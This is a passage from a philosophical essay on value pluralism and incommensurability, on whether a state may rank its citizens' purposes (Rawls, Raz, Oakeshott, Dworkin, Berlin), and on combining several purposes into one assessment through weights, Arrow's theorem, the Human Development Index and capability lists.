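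Chang calls this a *nominal-notable comparison*. A *notable* example of a value is an exceptionally fine one, and a *nominal* example is an exceptionally poor one. A notable example is always better than a nominal one with respect to that value.

She then imagines a series of painters from Talentlessi up to Michelangelo, each slightly better than the last. Surely a tiny improvement can't turn a painter whom we can compare with Mozart into one whom we can't. If so, we can compare Mozart with every painter in the series, including Michelangelo. If neither Mozart nor Michelangelo is more creative, and they are not equally creative, they must be on a par.

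This argument has the same form as the ancient paradox of the heap. Removing one grain never seems to turn a heap of sand into something else, but removing enough of them does. Elson, one of Chang's critics, has asked whether her argument is a version of the paradox. The suspicion is reasonable, because a series can contain a boundary even if no single step seems to cross it. The comparison with Talentlessi does not depend on the series, so the objection does not apply to it.

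Chang has a more persuasive example. Eunice is a talented philosopher, and a colleague is almost exactly like her but slightly more proficient technically and slightly less clear. Neither seems more talented than the other, and a slightly better version of Eunice might still not be more talented than the colleague. So the premises of the small-improvement argument are true of these two, but it would be absurd to call such similar philosophers incomparable. The argument therefore can't prove incomparability.

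Wlodek Rabinowicz defines parity in terms of rational preference, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. One option is better than another if reason requires us to prefer it, and two options are on a par if reason permits us to prefer either. On this definition, two reasonable citizens could want different national projects without either being mistaken.

### Vagueness and ignorance

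Another explanation is that "better" is vague. Some men are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, and counting their hairs would not settle the matter. Perhaps it is likewise neither true nor false that the legal career is better than the clarinet career. The first premise of the small-improvement argument, that neither career is better, would then not be true.

The simplest reason to accept this explanation is that everyone already agrees that ordinary words have borderline cases. If this vagueness can explain the hard choices, we don't need a fourth relation.

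Broome has a more ambitious argument, set out in the earlier Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry. He holds the clarinet career fixed and ranks possible legal careers from best to worst. The best are better than the clarinet career, the worst are worse, and in a zone between them neither career seems better. It is hard to believe that this zone has a sharp edge, where one legal career is definitely better than the clarinet career and the next, which pays a dollar less, is definitely not. So near the edge it should be indeterminate whether the legal career is better.

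Broome argues that a zone of real incomparability could not have a blurred edge like this. According to his "collapsing principle", if it is false that the clarinet career is better than the legal one, and not false that the legal one is better, then the legal one is better. Both conditions hold at the blurred edge, so the legal career is definitely better there and the blur disappears. Since he thinks such comparisons are vague, Broome concludes that the middle zone is one of vagueness, not incomparability. However, philosophers have found many counterexamples to the collapsing principle, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy now advises caution about his conclusion.

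Tucker rejects vagueness for a different reason. He thinks "intrinsically better than" must have one precise meaning because it is so critical to practical reasoning. But an important word can still be vague. "Alive" is as important as any word in medicine, and it has borderline cases.

The last explanation is that we don't know how the options compare. Donald Regan believes that, of any two options, either one is better or they are exactly equal, although we often can't tell which. When options are as different as the two careers, he thinks we are never justified in saying that neither is better, only that we don't know. Some philosophers support the same conclusion by arguing that, because of how comparatives such as "better" work in language, one of any two things is always at least as good as the other.

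Chang replies with the example of a university committee choosing between a metaphysician and a moral philosopher. Its members read all the candidates' work, ask for opinions from across the country, and think carefully. If they then conclude that neither candidate is more talented, she says, their long investigation is evidence for a positive judgement, not merely an admission that they are unsure.

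Confident committees have been wrong before, so this does not refute Regan. Ignorance must also explain some of Joan and Martin's disagreement, but less convincingly once they agree about everything the projects would bring. They could then be ignorant only of the correct weights, and it is hard to imagine what could make it true that a cathedral's beauty counts for exactly 1.37 times as much as the discovery of ancient microbes. Vagueness and parity both avoid this problem, and the arguments are not strong enough to decide between them.

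The difference between vagueness and parity may not matter much to parliament. If the projects are on a par, it may choose either. If it is indeterminate which is better, nobody can truthfully say that parliament chose the worse one. On either view, a large enough improvement to one project would make it better than the other. Chang accepts that one of two careers on a par can become better if its salary rises enough. Similarly, a Mars mission that led to a cure for malaria would be more worthwhile than most cathedrals.

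### Great purposes and trivial ones

Nominal-notable comparisons, which compare an outstanding example of one value with a slight example of another, suggest that a pluralist who can't rank medicine above scholarship can still rank either of them above collecting beer mats. Curing a common disease is an outstanding way to relieve suffering, while a complete national collection of beer mats would add only slightly to knowledge. The pluralist can call the cure more worthwhile without any rate of exchange between relief and knowledge, and without deciding whether medicine is a better purpose than astronomy.

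Chang's argument does not quite establish this. In her example, "notable" and "nominal" describe how creative the two artists are, so it is true by definition that Mozart is more creative than Talentlessi. If we call collecting beer mats nominal with respect to *worth*, it is also true by definition that medicine is more worthwhile, but only because we have already called collecting them trivial. To avoid assuming the answer, we have to call collecting a nominal example of some other value, such as knowledge.

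The comparison is then no longer true by definition, and some comparisons of this kind are false. The best pun ever made is an outstanding example of wit, while dragging a man out of a river by his hair, after dropping him twice, is a very poor example of a rescue. If we had to choose, we should still prefer the rescue, because saving a life matters more than being funny.

Chang argues that no ranking of the values themselves, such as one with life at the top and wit near the bottom, holds in every choice. She imagines an emergency doctor who could spend 20 hours a day saving lives but spends 16, and uses some of the remaining time to enjoy fine meals. The doctor has not made a mistake about the value of life, because running a whole life involves different considerations from treating a bleeding patient.

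So a pluralist who wants to exclude trivial purposes needs a standard within each value and a rough idea of how much that value matters in the choice at hand. People often find it easier to agree on standards within values than on a common measure. For example, the man who counts blades of grass arrives at a total that explains nothing else and will be out of date as soon as the lawn grows. People who disagree about whether knowledge is more important than beauty can agree that his count adds little to knowledge. They may still disagree about less obvious cases, as Gallie's supporters did even about what counted as good bowling.

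The man can also say that his critics are looking at the wrong value, since his counting may be a fine example of patience even if it is a poor example of knowledge. To show that a goal is trivial, a critic has to consider every value it might plausibly realise and find that it does badly on all of those that matter. This makes triviality hard to prove, but considering only one value is not enough to justify the charge.

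Berlin's limits on pluralism do not rule out trivial national purposes. In his address in The New York Review of Books, he imagines people who worship trees only because they are made of wood, and he puts their values outside the human horizon because he can't understand what they are doing. Collecting beer mats or playing slot machines is easy to understand, but it is still too small a purpose for a nation.

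The test does not exclude Sparta either. A city of soldiers may be an outstanding example of courage and loyalty, so its purpose is not trivial. To condemn Sparta, a pluralist has to object to what it did badly or to the harm it did, rather than to the triviality of its purpose.

Many other purposes fall between medicine and beer mats. Joan's chess culture is neither a negligible nor an outstanding example of skill, company or enjoyment. A series of small improvements could turn a town's chess club into something that deserved a country's attention, and nominal-notable comparisons don't show where in that series the chess stops being a pastime.

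## Does a society have purposes, and may it rank its members' goals?

A parliament that chooses between a cathedral, a Mars mission and a chess culture assumes that a country can have a purpose, and that a government may choose one because it is more worthwhile than the others. Many political philosophers deny at least one of these assumptions. On their view, a government could judge the worth of goals correctly and still have no right to act on its judgement.

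### Three things people call a society's purpose

People use "a society's purpose" to mean the aims its members share, the aims its institutions are designed to serve, or the aims an observer reads into its conduct. Rawls draws similar distinctions in games. The rules of baseball set the aim of scoring the most runs. The players have their own motives, such as excitement or exercise. The game may also serve social purposes that none of them know about. The players may all want a good game, too, which they can have only if the sides are fairly even and everyone follows the rules.

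People who want the same thing do not necessarily share an aim. Grant and Lee, for example, opposing generals in the American Civil War, both wanted to hold Richmond. On Rawls's account, people share an aim when they pursue it under an agreed scheme and each can take pleasure in what the others do. A country fighting off an invasion may meet this standard, but one in which everyone wants to be rich may not.

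Institutions can serve an aim that few members hold. Sparta's training prepared boys for war, whatever each boy wanted, and a school that monks founded to train priests may still teach Latin to students who will enter other professions.

Inferring a society's purposes from its conduct is less reliable. Spending, for example, does not show whether a goal is final or instrumental. A country may spend more on prisons than on universities without having punishment as its final goal, and its citizens may regret every prison they pay for. If the government closes prisons when crime falls, punishment was probably a means.

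A criterion of worth applies to goals that somebody holds or that somebody designed an institution to serve. Aristotle's complaint about Sparta concerned the goal its constitution was designed to serve. If nobody holds the aim the visitor describes, he can still criticise the effects of the country's conduct, but not its choice of goal.

### Common rules without a common end

The philosopher Michael Oakeshott thought that a free state should have no purpose of its own. In *On Human Conduct* (1975), he distinguished *enterprise association*, in which people join together to achieve something, as a fishing crew does, from *civil association*, in which they only acknowledge the same laws. Laws in a civil association set conditions on how people act but let them decide what to achieve. For example, a law against arson forbids only a certain way of lighting fires. Oakeshott objected to turning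 the state into an enterprise because membership is compulsory. Citizens who dislike the national purpose would still have to pay for it, whereas a fisherman who tires of fishing can leave the crew.

The economist Friedrich Hayek reached a similar conclusion with a different argument. In *The Road to Serfdom* (1944), he argued that a government could direct a whole economy by a single plan only if it had a complete ranking of human needs and values, which nobody has. People can cooperate without such a ranking if they have common rules of property and contract. A carpenter can make pews for a church he would never enter, because he and the priest need to agree only on the pews and the price.

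These are good arguments against organising a whole society around one end, as Sparta did, but they are weaker against a modest purpose. A national opera might cost each taxpayer a few pounds a year and require nothing else of them, and a parliament that funds it has to compare only the options in front of it. People can prefer ending a famine to repainting bridges without a complete ranking of human values.

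Existing governments also favour some goals over others. Schools teach music and history but not how to play slot machines, and states give medals to surgeons and cellists but not to collectors of beer mats. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy* quotes George Sher's argument that no government can avoid giving its citizens incentives or shaping their preferences by non-rational means. Even in a state without a cultural policy, laws on working hours affect whether people have time to sing in a choir.

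However, a government can affect a way of life without aiming to. Hume (2024), in *Neutrality, Cultural Literacy, and Arts Funding*, defines neutrality as requiring that the state not aim to support some reasonable ways of life over others, though its policies may help some more than others. For example, a new motorway is good for people who love driving, but the government may have built it to move freight.

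Medals are harder to explain in this way, because an honours list exists to single out some achievements as admirable. School timetables are a mixed case. Reading and arithmetic are useful for almost any life, but a school that teaches poetry and not card tricks has probably judged poetry more worthwhile. A society that met Oakeshott's standard would therefore look rather different from any existing country, which shows that the standard is demanding but doesn't show that it is wrong.

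### Rawls on excellence and social union

*State neutrality* is the view that a government should not justify its policies by ranking its citizens' ways of life. Rawls reaches a version of it by asking which principles of justice people would choose in the "original position", where they do not know their own talents, social position or idea of a good life. They know that they may turn out to have a religion or cultural interests that matter a great deal to them. Rawls thinks they would therefore not authorise the state to maximise excellence by some standard, because it might restrict their freedom in pursuit of that standard.

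Rawls says that people can obviously compare the intrinsic value of things, and that one person's work is often beyond question better than another's. But he denies that anyone may claim more liberty or a larger share of resources because their activities are more excellent. He also thinks justice rules out some goals altogether, because a desire that conflicts with its principles has no value. Wanting to count blades of grass doesn't conflict with them, so a man who spends his life doing that has the same liberties as a surgeon.

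Rawls admits that a moderate perfectionism, which treats excellence as one consideration among several, is much harder to argue against. He replies that standards of excellence are too unsettled for public use. People tend to fall back on them when they can't make a case from justice, for instance when they want to prohibit a sexual relationship as "degrading" but can't show that it violates anyone's rights. This is a good warning about prohibitions, but it is less convincing as an objection to a state prize for poetry.

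Rawls thinks people can share ends even if the state may not rank their goals. They do so by forming *social unions*, in which they share final ends and value their common activities for their own sake. He contrasts these with a *private society*, whose members have separate or competing ends and value their institutions only as means. As an example of a social union, he imagines an orchestra whose musicians could each have learned any of the instruments. Each perfects one, and together they realise abilities that none of them could have developed alone.

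Rawls describes a just society as a "social union of social unions". Its members would take part in many families, clubs, churches and sciences, and they would share the further end of maintaining just institutions. He denies that this gives the society a dominant end, such as religious unity, cultural excellence or national power. Rawls's citizens share common laws, as Oakeshott's do, but upholding those laws together is also one of their final goals.

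Rawls says that, from the standpoint of political justice, we should not rank social unions by value. Yet he concludes that the collective activity of justice is "the preeminent form of human flourishing". A woman who votes dutifully but cares most about her chess club might ask why politics ranks above chess. Rawls could answer that he is describing what citizens would find good, and that a government may not use this as a reason to favour politics over chess. But his conclusion is still a ranking, and it depends on the Aristotelian Principle, which he offered only as a claim about what people tend to enjoy.

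Later defenders of neutrality often appeal to respect for persons. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Charles Larmore thinks that we respect people as reasoners only if we can justify our political principles to them as well as to ourselves. A perfectionist can reply that people can revise their views, so a government that openly gives its reasons for preferring one pursuit to another treats them as reasoners. Martha Nussbaum answers that people's doctrines are so central to their search for meaning that publicly disparaging those doctrines marks the people who hold them as less worthy citizens. Her answer fits religion well, but few people would feel like second-class citizens because the state subsidised violins and not model railways.

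The same entry raises a difficulty about which views deserve this respect. If the state must respect only views that survive new evidence and critical reflection, it need not be neutral about astrology. If it must respect every sincere attempt to find meaning in life, it has to be neutral about nearly everything, but respect for people's ability to reason would not explain that neutrality.

### Raz on autonomy

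*State perfectionism* is the view that a government may promote some ways of life because they are better than others. Hurka points out that whether this threatens freedom depends on what a perfectionist counts as good. If autonomy is one of those goods, perfectionism favours liberty.

Joseph Raz is the best-known defender of a view of this kind. In *Freedom and Autonomy* (1986), a chapter of his book *The Morality of Freedom*, he argues that political freedom rests on the ideal of autonomy together with pluralism. An autonomous person needs an adequate range of worthwhile options. Raz thinks autonomy is valuable only when people use it to pursue something good, so the state has no reason to provide or protect bad options for autonomy's sake. On this view, a town with forty kinds of slot machine and nothing else to do offers very little autonomy, even though its residents have many options.

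The state therefore has a duty to maintain worthwhile options as well as a duty not to interfere. It may subsidise a choir or tax slot machines. But Raz allows coercion only to prevent harm, including harm to the person coerced, so the state could not force a harmless idler to join the choir.

Raz can say this without ranking every way of life, because he believes that many good ones are incompatible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a restricted principle of neutrality that suits his view. If several ideals have followers in a society and reason cannot rank them, the state should support them neutrally. A government could then treat medicine and scholarship even-handedly and still favour both over slot machines. But it would have to judge which ideals reason can't rank, and officials who are merely unsure how to rank two ideals might easily conclude that reason can't rank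 them.

*Revisiting Raz on Autonomy* calls Raz's claim about bad options too strong, and Wall, in *Autonomy and Options*, argues that some people need access to bad options to have an adequate range. For example, a former gambler who walks past the casino every evening may be shaping his life in a way he could not if the government had closed it. But the casino may ruin his neighbour, so although the government has reason to consider what the former gambler would lose, that loss is not a decisive reason to keep the casino open.

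The claim also applies only to worthless options, so it gives the state no reason to discourage crosswords, which are trivial but have some worth. At most, the state may decline to fund them.

Jeremy Waldron objects that a government manipulates and insults people when it makes some options easier or harder to pursue in order to improve their choices. Sher replies that all governments affect people's options in this way anyway, so doing it deliberately does not reduce autonomy any further. This may answer the charge about autonomy, but it does not remove the insult. A walker might be insulted by a fence the council put up to make him exercise more, though not by a hill that slows him down. Ronald Dworkin similarly claimed a right to "ethical independence", under which a society's culture should grow out of the free decisions of millions of people rather than majority votes.

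Perfectionists answer that a government also assumes citizens can be mistaken when it enforces a disputed view of justice, and that nobody thinks this denies their equal status. The comparison is partly fair, but a state enforcing justice can tell the mistaken citizen that somebody else has a claim on him, which it can't tell someone who merely prefers slot machines to choirs.

### Should the state pay for the ballet?

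Suppose a city's ballet company will close without public money, and most taxpayers never go to the ballet. Oakeshott's civil association could not make improving public taste its purpose, so it would leave the funding to people who want to support the ballet.

Rawls would not let the city fund the ballet for its intrinsic value if other people have to pay and get nothing in return. He would allow a subsidy that helped secure equal liberties and served the long-term interests of the least advantaged. The Other Journal's *Art in Public* (2009) suggests that this kind of argument works better for funding arts education than for funding artists.

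Rawls also describes an "exchange branch" of government, through which citizens can agree to tax themselves for public goods. They may do so for any reason, including a belief that ballet is a great art, because nobody pays without consenting. A society could spend a sizeable part of its resources on culture this way. Hume points out that if the benefits reach everyone, people who refuse to contribute will enjoy them for nothing. A city could sometimes prevent this, for instance by charging non-contributors to enter a park, but the park would then hardly be public.

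Joel Feinberg defended subsidies on perfectionist grounds. He imagined an indignant taxpayer who thinks people should pay for a facility only in proportion to how much they benefit from it. Feinberg answered that some things, such as an esoteric mathematical proof or an atonal sonata, are worth valuing even if they benefit nobody. According to The Other Journal, Richard Manning replied that this misses the taxpayer's point, which was about who benefits. Manning thinks it would be better to tell him that his principle is false, since justice does not require that everyone get a return on every project their taxes support. That seems right, since most people accept that a childless man should help pay for schools. But Manning's reply only removes the taxpayer's objection, and doesn't give him a reason to pay for ballet in particular.

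Dworkin wanted to give such a reason without ranking lives. *Can a Liberal State Support Art?* (Dworkin 1985) begins with the two usual approaches, the "economic" and the "lofty". An economic argument might show that a museum pays for itself by attracting visitors, but few ballet companies pay for themselves. A lofty argument relies on the excellence of art, but Hume quotes Dworkin's view that no government should assume it is more worthwhile to look at a Titian than to watch football on television.

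His alternative compares the arts to a shared language. Artists and audiences depend on a stock of forms and conventions, much as speakers depend on a vocabulary, and this "cultural structure" can become richer or poorer. A comedian can parody an opera, for example, only if the audience has some idea of what operas are like. The Other Journal sets out the argument in steps, which come to this:

1. It is better for people to have a rich cultural structure than a poor one.
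2. Everyone benefits from a rich structure, including people who take no part in the arts.
3. Justice requires each generation to leave the next a fair share of resources, and these include the cultural structure.
4. The state may act to make sure that this happens.
5. Therefore, if subsidies are an effective way to protect the structure, the state may subsidise the arts.

The subsidy must protect the structure and not promote any particular content. Critics have attacked nearly every part of this view. Murray, who is sympathetic to Dworkin, concedes in *Liberalism, Art, and Funding* that they have undermined Dworkin's main arguments, and he hopes to answer only some of their objections. Harry Brighouse argues that citizens should be able to see that a policy has the benefits the government claims for it. Nobody can say in advance which subsidies will enrich a culture, so a citizen can reasonably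 doubt that subsidizing the ballet will do so. But the same is true of basic research in mathematics, and that does not seem to make it wrong for a government to fund mathematicians.

The word "rich" is a bigger problem. If a structure is richer when it contains more possibilities, a new style of video game may enrich it as much as a new ballet, and Dworkin has no reason for confining his case to high art. If it is richer when it contains better possibilities, the state is ranking them after all. A grants committee also has to fund particular dance companies rather than the structure in general, and its members will find it hard to choose between two of them without asking which is better.

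Hume offers a newer defence, based on what he calls cultural literacy. Publicly funded art that reflects many kinds of lives helps people to understand each other and themselves. People who never visit a theatre benefit too, because they live among others who understand them better. He adds a useful test of whether a neutral justification is sincere, which is that it must show the policy to be an efficient and effective way to achieve its neutral aim. Public funding for plays about the lives of recent immigrants might pass this test. The case for funding a classical ballet company is weaker, and a football league that brought together people from different neighbourhoods might promote mutual understanding better than either.

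A state perfectionist can say that ballet is worthwhile and will disappear without help, and need not say that it is better than football. Football fills its stadiums without a subsidy, so a government that wanted to keep both options open would spend the money on ballet. Dworkin's contrast between Titian and football therefore makes perfectionism look more snobbish than it has to be. The perfectionist does have to say that ballet is more worth saving than collecting beer mats, which may also be dying out.

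Taxation is compulsory, and Gerald Gaus argues that every use of state power is coercive and needs a justification. *Liberal Neutrality and Moderate Perfectionism* replies that the indirect coercion in moderate perfectionist policies is justifiable. Gaus's worry also applies to non-perfectionists, because a taxpayer must pay the same amount whether the city cites the excellence of ballet or the needs of future generations.

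### From plural values to liberty

Berlin thought that value pluralism supports individual liberty. His argument in *Two Concepts of Liberty* starts from his pluralism and runs roughly as follows:

1. Because ultimate ends conflict and have no common measure, people have to choose between them, and they lose something whichever they choose.
2. This is why the freedom to choose matters so much to them.
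3. A society should therefore guarantee each person some negative liberty, meaning freedom from interference by others.

The first premise is that somebody has to choose, but it doesn't specify who. A Spartan magistrate could agree that courage conflicts with learning and that every choice between them involves a loss, and still make the choice for everyone. People who have to choose also don't always value the freedom to do so. A doctor with one dose of medicine and two dying patients might be glad if somebody else decided.

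Even if freedom of choice is very valuable, it is one value among others, and if values are incommensurable, it has no automatic priority over equality, public order or loyalty. Bourke (2011), in *The Politics of Incommensurability*, calls this the "priority problem" and thinks it affects attempts to justify a political view by appeal to pluralism. Pluralists have drawn very different conclusions. John Gray argued that pluralism undermines liberalism and should lead instead to a *modus vivendi*, a workable peace between different ways of life. Berlin later told the philosopher Ramin Jahanbegloo that he believed in both liberalism and pluralism but did not think they were logically connected.

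Berlin also argued that monism is dangerous, because someone who believes in a single true answer may decide that people's "real", rational selves want it too, and then coerce them in the name of their own freedom. Barlow (2013), in *Value Monism and its Consequences*, replies that the danger comes from the content of people's aims and not from monism. A monist may doubt that he has found the right answer. Even if he is certain, he has a reason not to tyrannise people if his system of values includes a duty to treat them with dignity. Pluralism does not rule out tyranny, since a ruler can admit that liberty is a real value and sacrifice it to national glory with sincere regret.

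William Galston and George Crowder both tried to repair the argument. In *Liberal Pluralism* (2002), Galston defends a presumption in favour of "expressive liberty", the freedom to live by one's own understanding of what gives life meaning. If there are many worthwhile lives and no ranking of them, a government can't justify forcing people from one into another by saying the second is better.

This does remove one common excuse for coercion. But a government might have other reasons, such as the need for soldiers. It could also argue that if neither life is better, nobody is worse off for living the one the government chose. To reject that argument, Galston needs the premise that coercion is bad in itself or that people should live by their own convictions. Both premises are plausible, but a pluralist could deny either.

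Crowder argued in 1994 that pluralism gives liberalism no support, then changed his mind. In *Liberalism and Value Pluralism* (2002), he argues that people who take plural values seriously should want a society with room for many of them, and that liberal societies have the most room. But liberal societies make some values hard to realise, including the close solidarity of a Spartan regiment. To show that they have the most room overall, Crowder has to count or weigh values, which is difficult without a common measure. A world with both Athens and Sparta may also have more variety than one with two copies of Athens.

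He also argues that choosing well between incommensurable values takes critical reflection, so people need the kind of autonomy that a liberal state can foster. This argument comes closer to closing the gap because it links liberty to pluralism instead of treating liberty as one more value. But it still assumes that individuals should make these choices for themselves, since if a council of elders chose for everyone, only the elders would need to reflect.

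The two repairs lead to different policies. Galston would allow a religious community to raise its children in ways that do little for their autonomy, as long as members are free to leave. Crowder wants the state to make sure the children learn to think critically about how they live. Both are pluralists and liberals, so their disagreement must come from their views on autonomy.

Bourke tries to avoid the priority problem by relying on considerations about knowledge and procedure, which he thinks support basic rights and a more participatory democracy. If no formula can rank a society's ends, there is a good case for letting the people who will live with the decision argue about it. But a majority may choose a society like Sparta even after a good debate, so the rights that protect the minority need a separate defence.

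Sparta took boys from their families at age seven to train them as soldiers. Pluralism helps explain what a boy lost, since he might have become a musician or a physician and lived just as well. The objection that he should have made the choice himself, once he was old enough, rests on the value of autonomy.

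## Combining several purposes into one assessment of a society

A critic can admire Sparta's courage and condemn what it did to its boys without combining the two judgements. But voters, governments and aid agencies often want to know how a society is doing overall, or which of two societies is doing better. To find out, they have to combine results on several purposes, even if those purposes have no common measure.

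### Three societies and two purposes

Suppose an assessor scores three societies from 0 to 100 on two purposes, health and learning. The learning score is the average years of schooling as a percentage of an upper limit of 12 years. The last two columns show the effect of raising the limit to 18.

| Society | Health | Learning | Average | Learning (18-year limit) | New average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
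| X | 80 | 40 | 60 | 26.7 | 53.3 |
| Y | 50 | 75 | 62.5 | 50 | 50 |
| Z | 45 | 35 | 40 | 23.3 | 34.2 |

X and Y both dominate Z, since each does better than Z on both health and schooling. We can therefore rank Z last without weighting the two purposes. But X is healthier than Y, and Y has more schooling, so ranking them requires a judgement about how much each purpose counts.

The usual method is a weighted average. If health has a weight of *w* and learning has the rest, the totals are:

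*X = 80w + 40(1 − w) = 40 + 40w*

*Y = 50w + 75(1 − w) = 75 − 25w*

X ranks first only if 65*w* is more than 35, which means health must have a weight above about 0.54. With equal weights, Y leads by 62.5 to 60. An assessor who gave health a weight of 0.55 would rank X first, even if they agreed with an assessor using equal weights on all the facts about both societies.

The meaning of equal weights depends on the units, so they are not a neutral compromise. Suppose the assessor decides that 12 years of school is too modest an ambition and raises the limit to 18. This divides every learning score by 1.5. With equal weights, X now leads by 53.3 to 50, although the amount of schooling in both societies is unchanged.

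This happens because weights set how many points on one measure offset a point on the other, and the new limit changes how much schooling a point represents. An extra year of school added about 8.3 points under the old limit and adds about 5.6 under the new one. Equal weights on the new scale therefore give the same ranking as weights of 0.6 for health and 0.4 for learning on the old scale, and 0.6 is more than X needs to rank ahead of Y. To keep her original judgement, the assessor would have to change the weights to 0.4 for health and 0.6 for learning, which puts Y ahead again by 50 to 48.

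It is therefore more useful to ask people how much schooling a society should give up to raise life expectancy by a year than to ask whether health and learning are equally important. The answer to the first question doesn't depend on the scales anyone uses to measure health and learning.

### Verdicts that hold for every reasonable weight

Amartya Sen thinks assessors often don't have to settle how much weight each purpose gets. In *Inequality Reexamined* (1992), he describes an "intersection approach", in which they consider every set of weights that people could reasonably defend and accept only the verdicts that hold under all of them. The result is a partial ordering, which ranks some pairs and leaves others unranked.

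Suppose that, with the 12-year limit, everyone in a debate would give health a weight between 0.3 and 0.5. X's total rises with the weight of health and Y's falls, so Y, which is ahead at 0.5, is also ahead at every lower weight. The assessor can rank all three societies even though people disagree about the weights. If some of them would go as high as 0.6, she cannot rank X against Y, but Z is still last.

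This method can also help to compare societies when neither dominates the other. A fourth society might score 51 for health and 20 for learning. Y does not dominate it, because its people are slightly healthier than Y's. But it ranks above Y only if health has more than 98 per cent of the weight, which hardly anyone would defend.

The assessment depends heavily on which weights count as reasonable. If the assessor allows every possible weight, she can report only cases of dominance. If she allows only a very narrow range, she has more or less imposed her own weights. Sen would leave the range to public discussion, where people have to give reasons.

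If X and Y are unranked, they may be incomparable or on a par, or one may be better and people may disagree about which.

### Arrow's theorem with dimensions instead of voters

Someone who thinks health and learning have no common measure may object to weights altogether and want the assessor to use only the societies' rankings on each dimension. A theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow shows that the assessor can do little with rankings alone.

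Arrow presented the theorem in *Social Choice and Individual Values* (1951), where it concerns voters who rank several options. It applies equally well if dimensions replace the voters and societies replace the options. Arrow looked for a method that turns the separate rankings into one complete and consistent ranking, and he set four conditions:

1. The method works whatever the rankings on the dimensions happen to be.
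2. If one society ranks above another on every dimension, it ranks above it overall.
3. The overall ranking of two societies depends only on how those two rank on each dimension, and not on any other society.
4. No single dimension decides every comparison regardless of the others.

He proved that no method can meet all four if there are three or more options. A method that meets the first three must let one dimension override all the others, so that whenever two societies differ on it, the one that does better on it ranks higher overall.

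The proof is short with two dimensions. X is ahead of Y on health, and Y is ahead of X on learning. Suppose the method ranks X above Y, and a society W is then added, with 45 for health and 60 for learning. Y must rank above W because it is ahead on both dimensions. X still ranks above Y, because adding W can't affect that comparison. So X must rank above W, although W does better on learning. The method has now followed health in two conflicts, and similar steps extend the result to every other pair.

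Calling X and Y equal doesn't help. Y still ranks above W, so X must too, and health again decides the ranking of X and W. Now suppose W improves to 60 for health and 90 for learning. X is still ahead of W on health and behind it on learning, so X must still rank above W. But W is now ahead of Y on both dimensions, so W must rank above Y. X must therefore rank above Y, which contradicts calling them equal. If the method had put Y above X at the start, learning would have decided everything.

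A rule that ranks societies by health, and uses learning only to break ties, meets the first three conditions. It would rank a nation of scholars below a nation where nobody can read if the second were very slightly healthier.

There are several ways to avoid this problem, each with a drawback. Sen's partial ordering drops the requirement of a complete ranking. An assessor who reports only dominance can meet all four conditions, but she cannot rank X against Y.

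Another way is to drop the third condition and give societies points for their position on each dimension. If the comparison includes only X and Y, and first place earns one point, they tie at one point each. If it also includes W, with its original scores, and first place earns two points and second place one, Y leads X by three points to two. X and Y have not changed, so it is hard to see why a third country's schools should affect which of them is doing better.

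One can also doubt the first condition. The philosopher Samir Okasha applied Arrow's theorem to scientists who choose between theories by accuracy, simplicity and other criteria. Michael Morreau replied that a theory's simplicity is fixed, so scientists don't need a method that would work if the simplicity rankings were different. His reply helps less with societies, because an assessor wants to use the same method next year, when the rankings may well have changed.

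The last option is to use more information than the rankings on each dimension. Sen showed that exact scores alone are not enough, because the assessor must also be able to compare scores across dimensions, for example by judging that a lead of 30 points in health matters less than a lead of 35 in learning. This brings back the dispute about weights, but it is usually the best approach, because rankings alone don't show whether a lead is huge or tiny.

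### The Human Development Index

The best-known weighted index is the Human Development Index, which the United Nations Development Programme has published since 1990. The Pakistani economist Mahbub ul Haq created it with a group of advisers that included Sen, who at first thought it too crude. Haq wanted a single number as simple as gross national product that better reflected how people live. He and his advisers chose health, education and income, partly because they could get figures for most countries.

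The index converts each dimension to a scale from 0 to 1:

*health = (life expectancy − 20) ÷ (85 − 20)*

*education = the average of (expected years of schooling ÷ 18) and (mean years of schooling ÷ 15)*

*income = (ln income per person − ln 100) ÷ (ln 75,000 − ln 100)*

*HDI = the cube root of (health × education × income)*

Expected years are the years of schooling a child starting school now can expect to receive, and mean years are the years adults have received. Income is in dollars, adjusted for local prices. Because the formula uses the logarithm (ln) of income, doubling a country's income adds the same amount to its income score whether the country is rich or poor. For example, a country with a life expectancy of 75, 15 expected and 9 mean years of schooling, and an income of $20,000 scores about 0.85 for life expectancy, 0.72 for schooling, 0.80 for income, and 0.79 overall.

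Until 2010, the Development Programme took the ordinary average of the three scores. It then switched to the geometric mean, the cube root of their product, so that high income could no longer fully make up for poor health. A country that scores 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 has an ordinary average of 0.70 but a geometric mean of 0.62.

The geometric mean also removes the problem of the upper limit in the three-society example. If the assessor divides every learning score by 1.5, every society's total falls by the same proportion, and Y stays ahead of X. (The limits within the education score still matter, because that score is an ordinary average.) But the lower limit becomes more important. Suppose the assessor decides that no society could score below 40 on health, and rescales scores so that 40 becomes 0 and 100 stays at 100. X's health score becomes 66.7 and Y's becomes 16.7. X then leads Y by 51.6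 to 35.4, whereas it trailed by 56.6 to 61.2 before the change.

In *Troubling Tradeoffs in the Human Development Index* (2012), the economist Martin Ravallion calculated that, under the new formula, an extra year of life expectancy had the same effect on Zimbabwe's score as an extra 51 cents of income per person. In the richest countries, an extra year was worth almost $9,000. The index's limits have changed since then, but the pattern remains. Under the formula above, an extra year is worth about $58 of income in a country with a life expectancy of 60 and an income of $1,000. It is worth about $5,000 where life expectancy is 82 and income is $50,000.

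Presumably nobody at the Development Programme meant to place so low a value on Zimbabweans' lives. The figure followed from a formula the Programme chose for other reasons. The High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP's *Counting What Counts* (2026), a report to the United Nations, describes equal weights like those in the index as transparent and easy to communicate, but "essentially arbitrary".

### Nussbaum's list and Sen's refusal

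Sen and Martha Nussbaum think we should judge a society by its members' *capabilities*, meaning what people are actually able to do and be. A man who fasts and a man who starves may eat equally little, but only the first has the capability to be well fed. Sen and Nussbaum disagree about whether philosophers should say which capabilities matter.

Nussbaum lists ten capabilities: life; bodily health; bodily integrity; senses, imagination and thought; emotions; practical reason; affiliation; relations with other species; play; and control over one's political and material environment. She holds that a just society must bring every citizen up to a threshold on all ten, and that more of one cannot make up for a shortfall in another. If the threshold were 45 on both dimensions of the earlier example, only Y would meet it, despite X's 80 for health.

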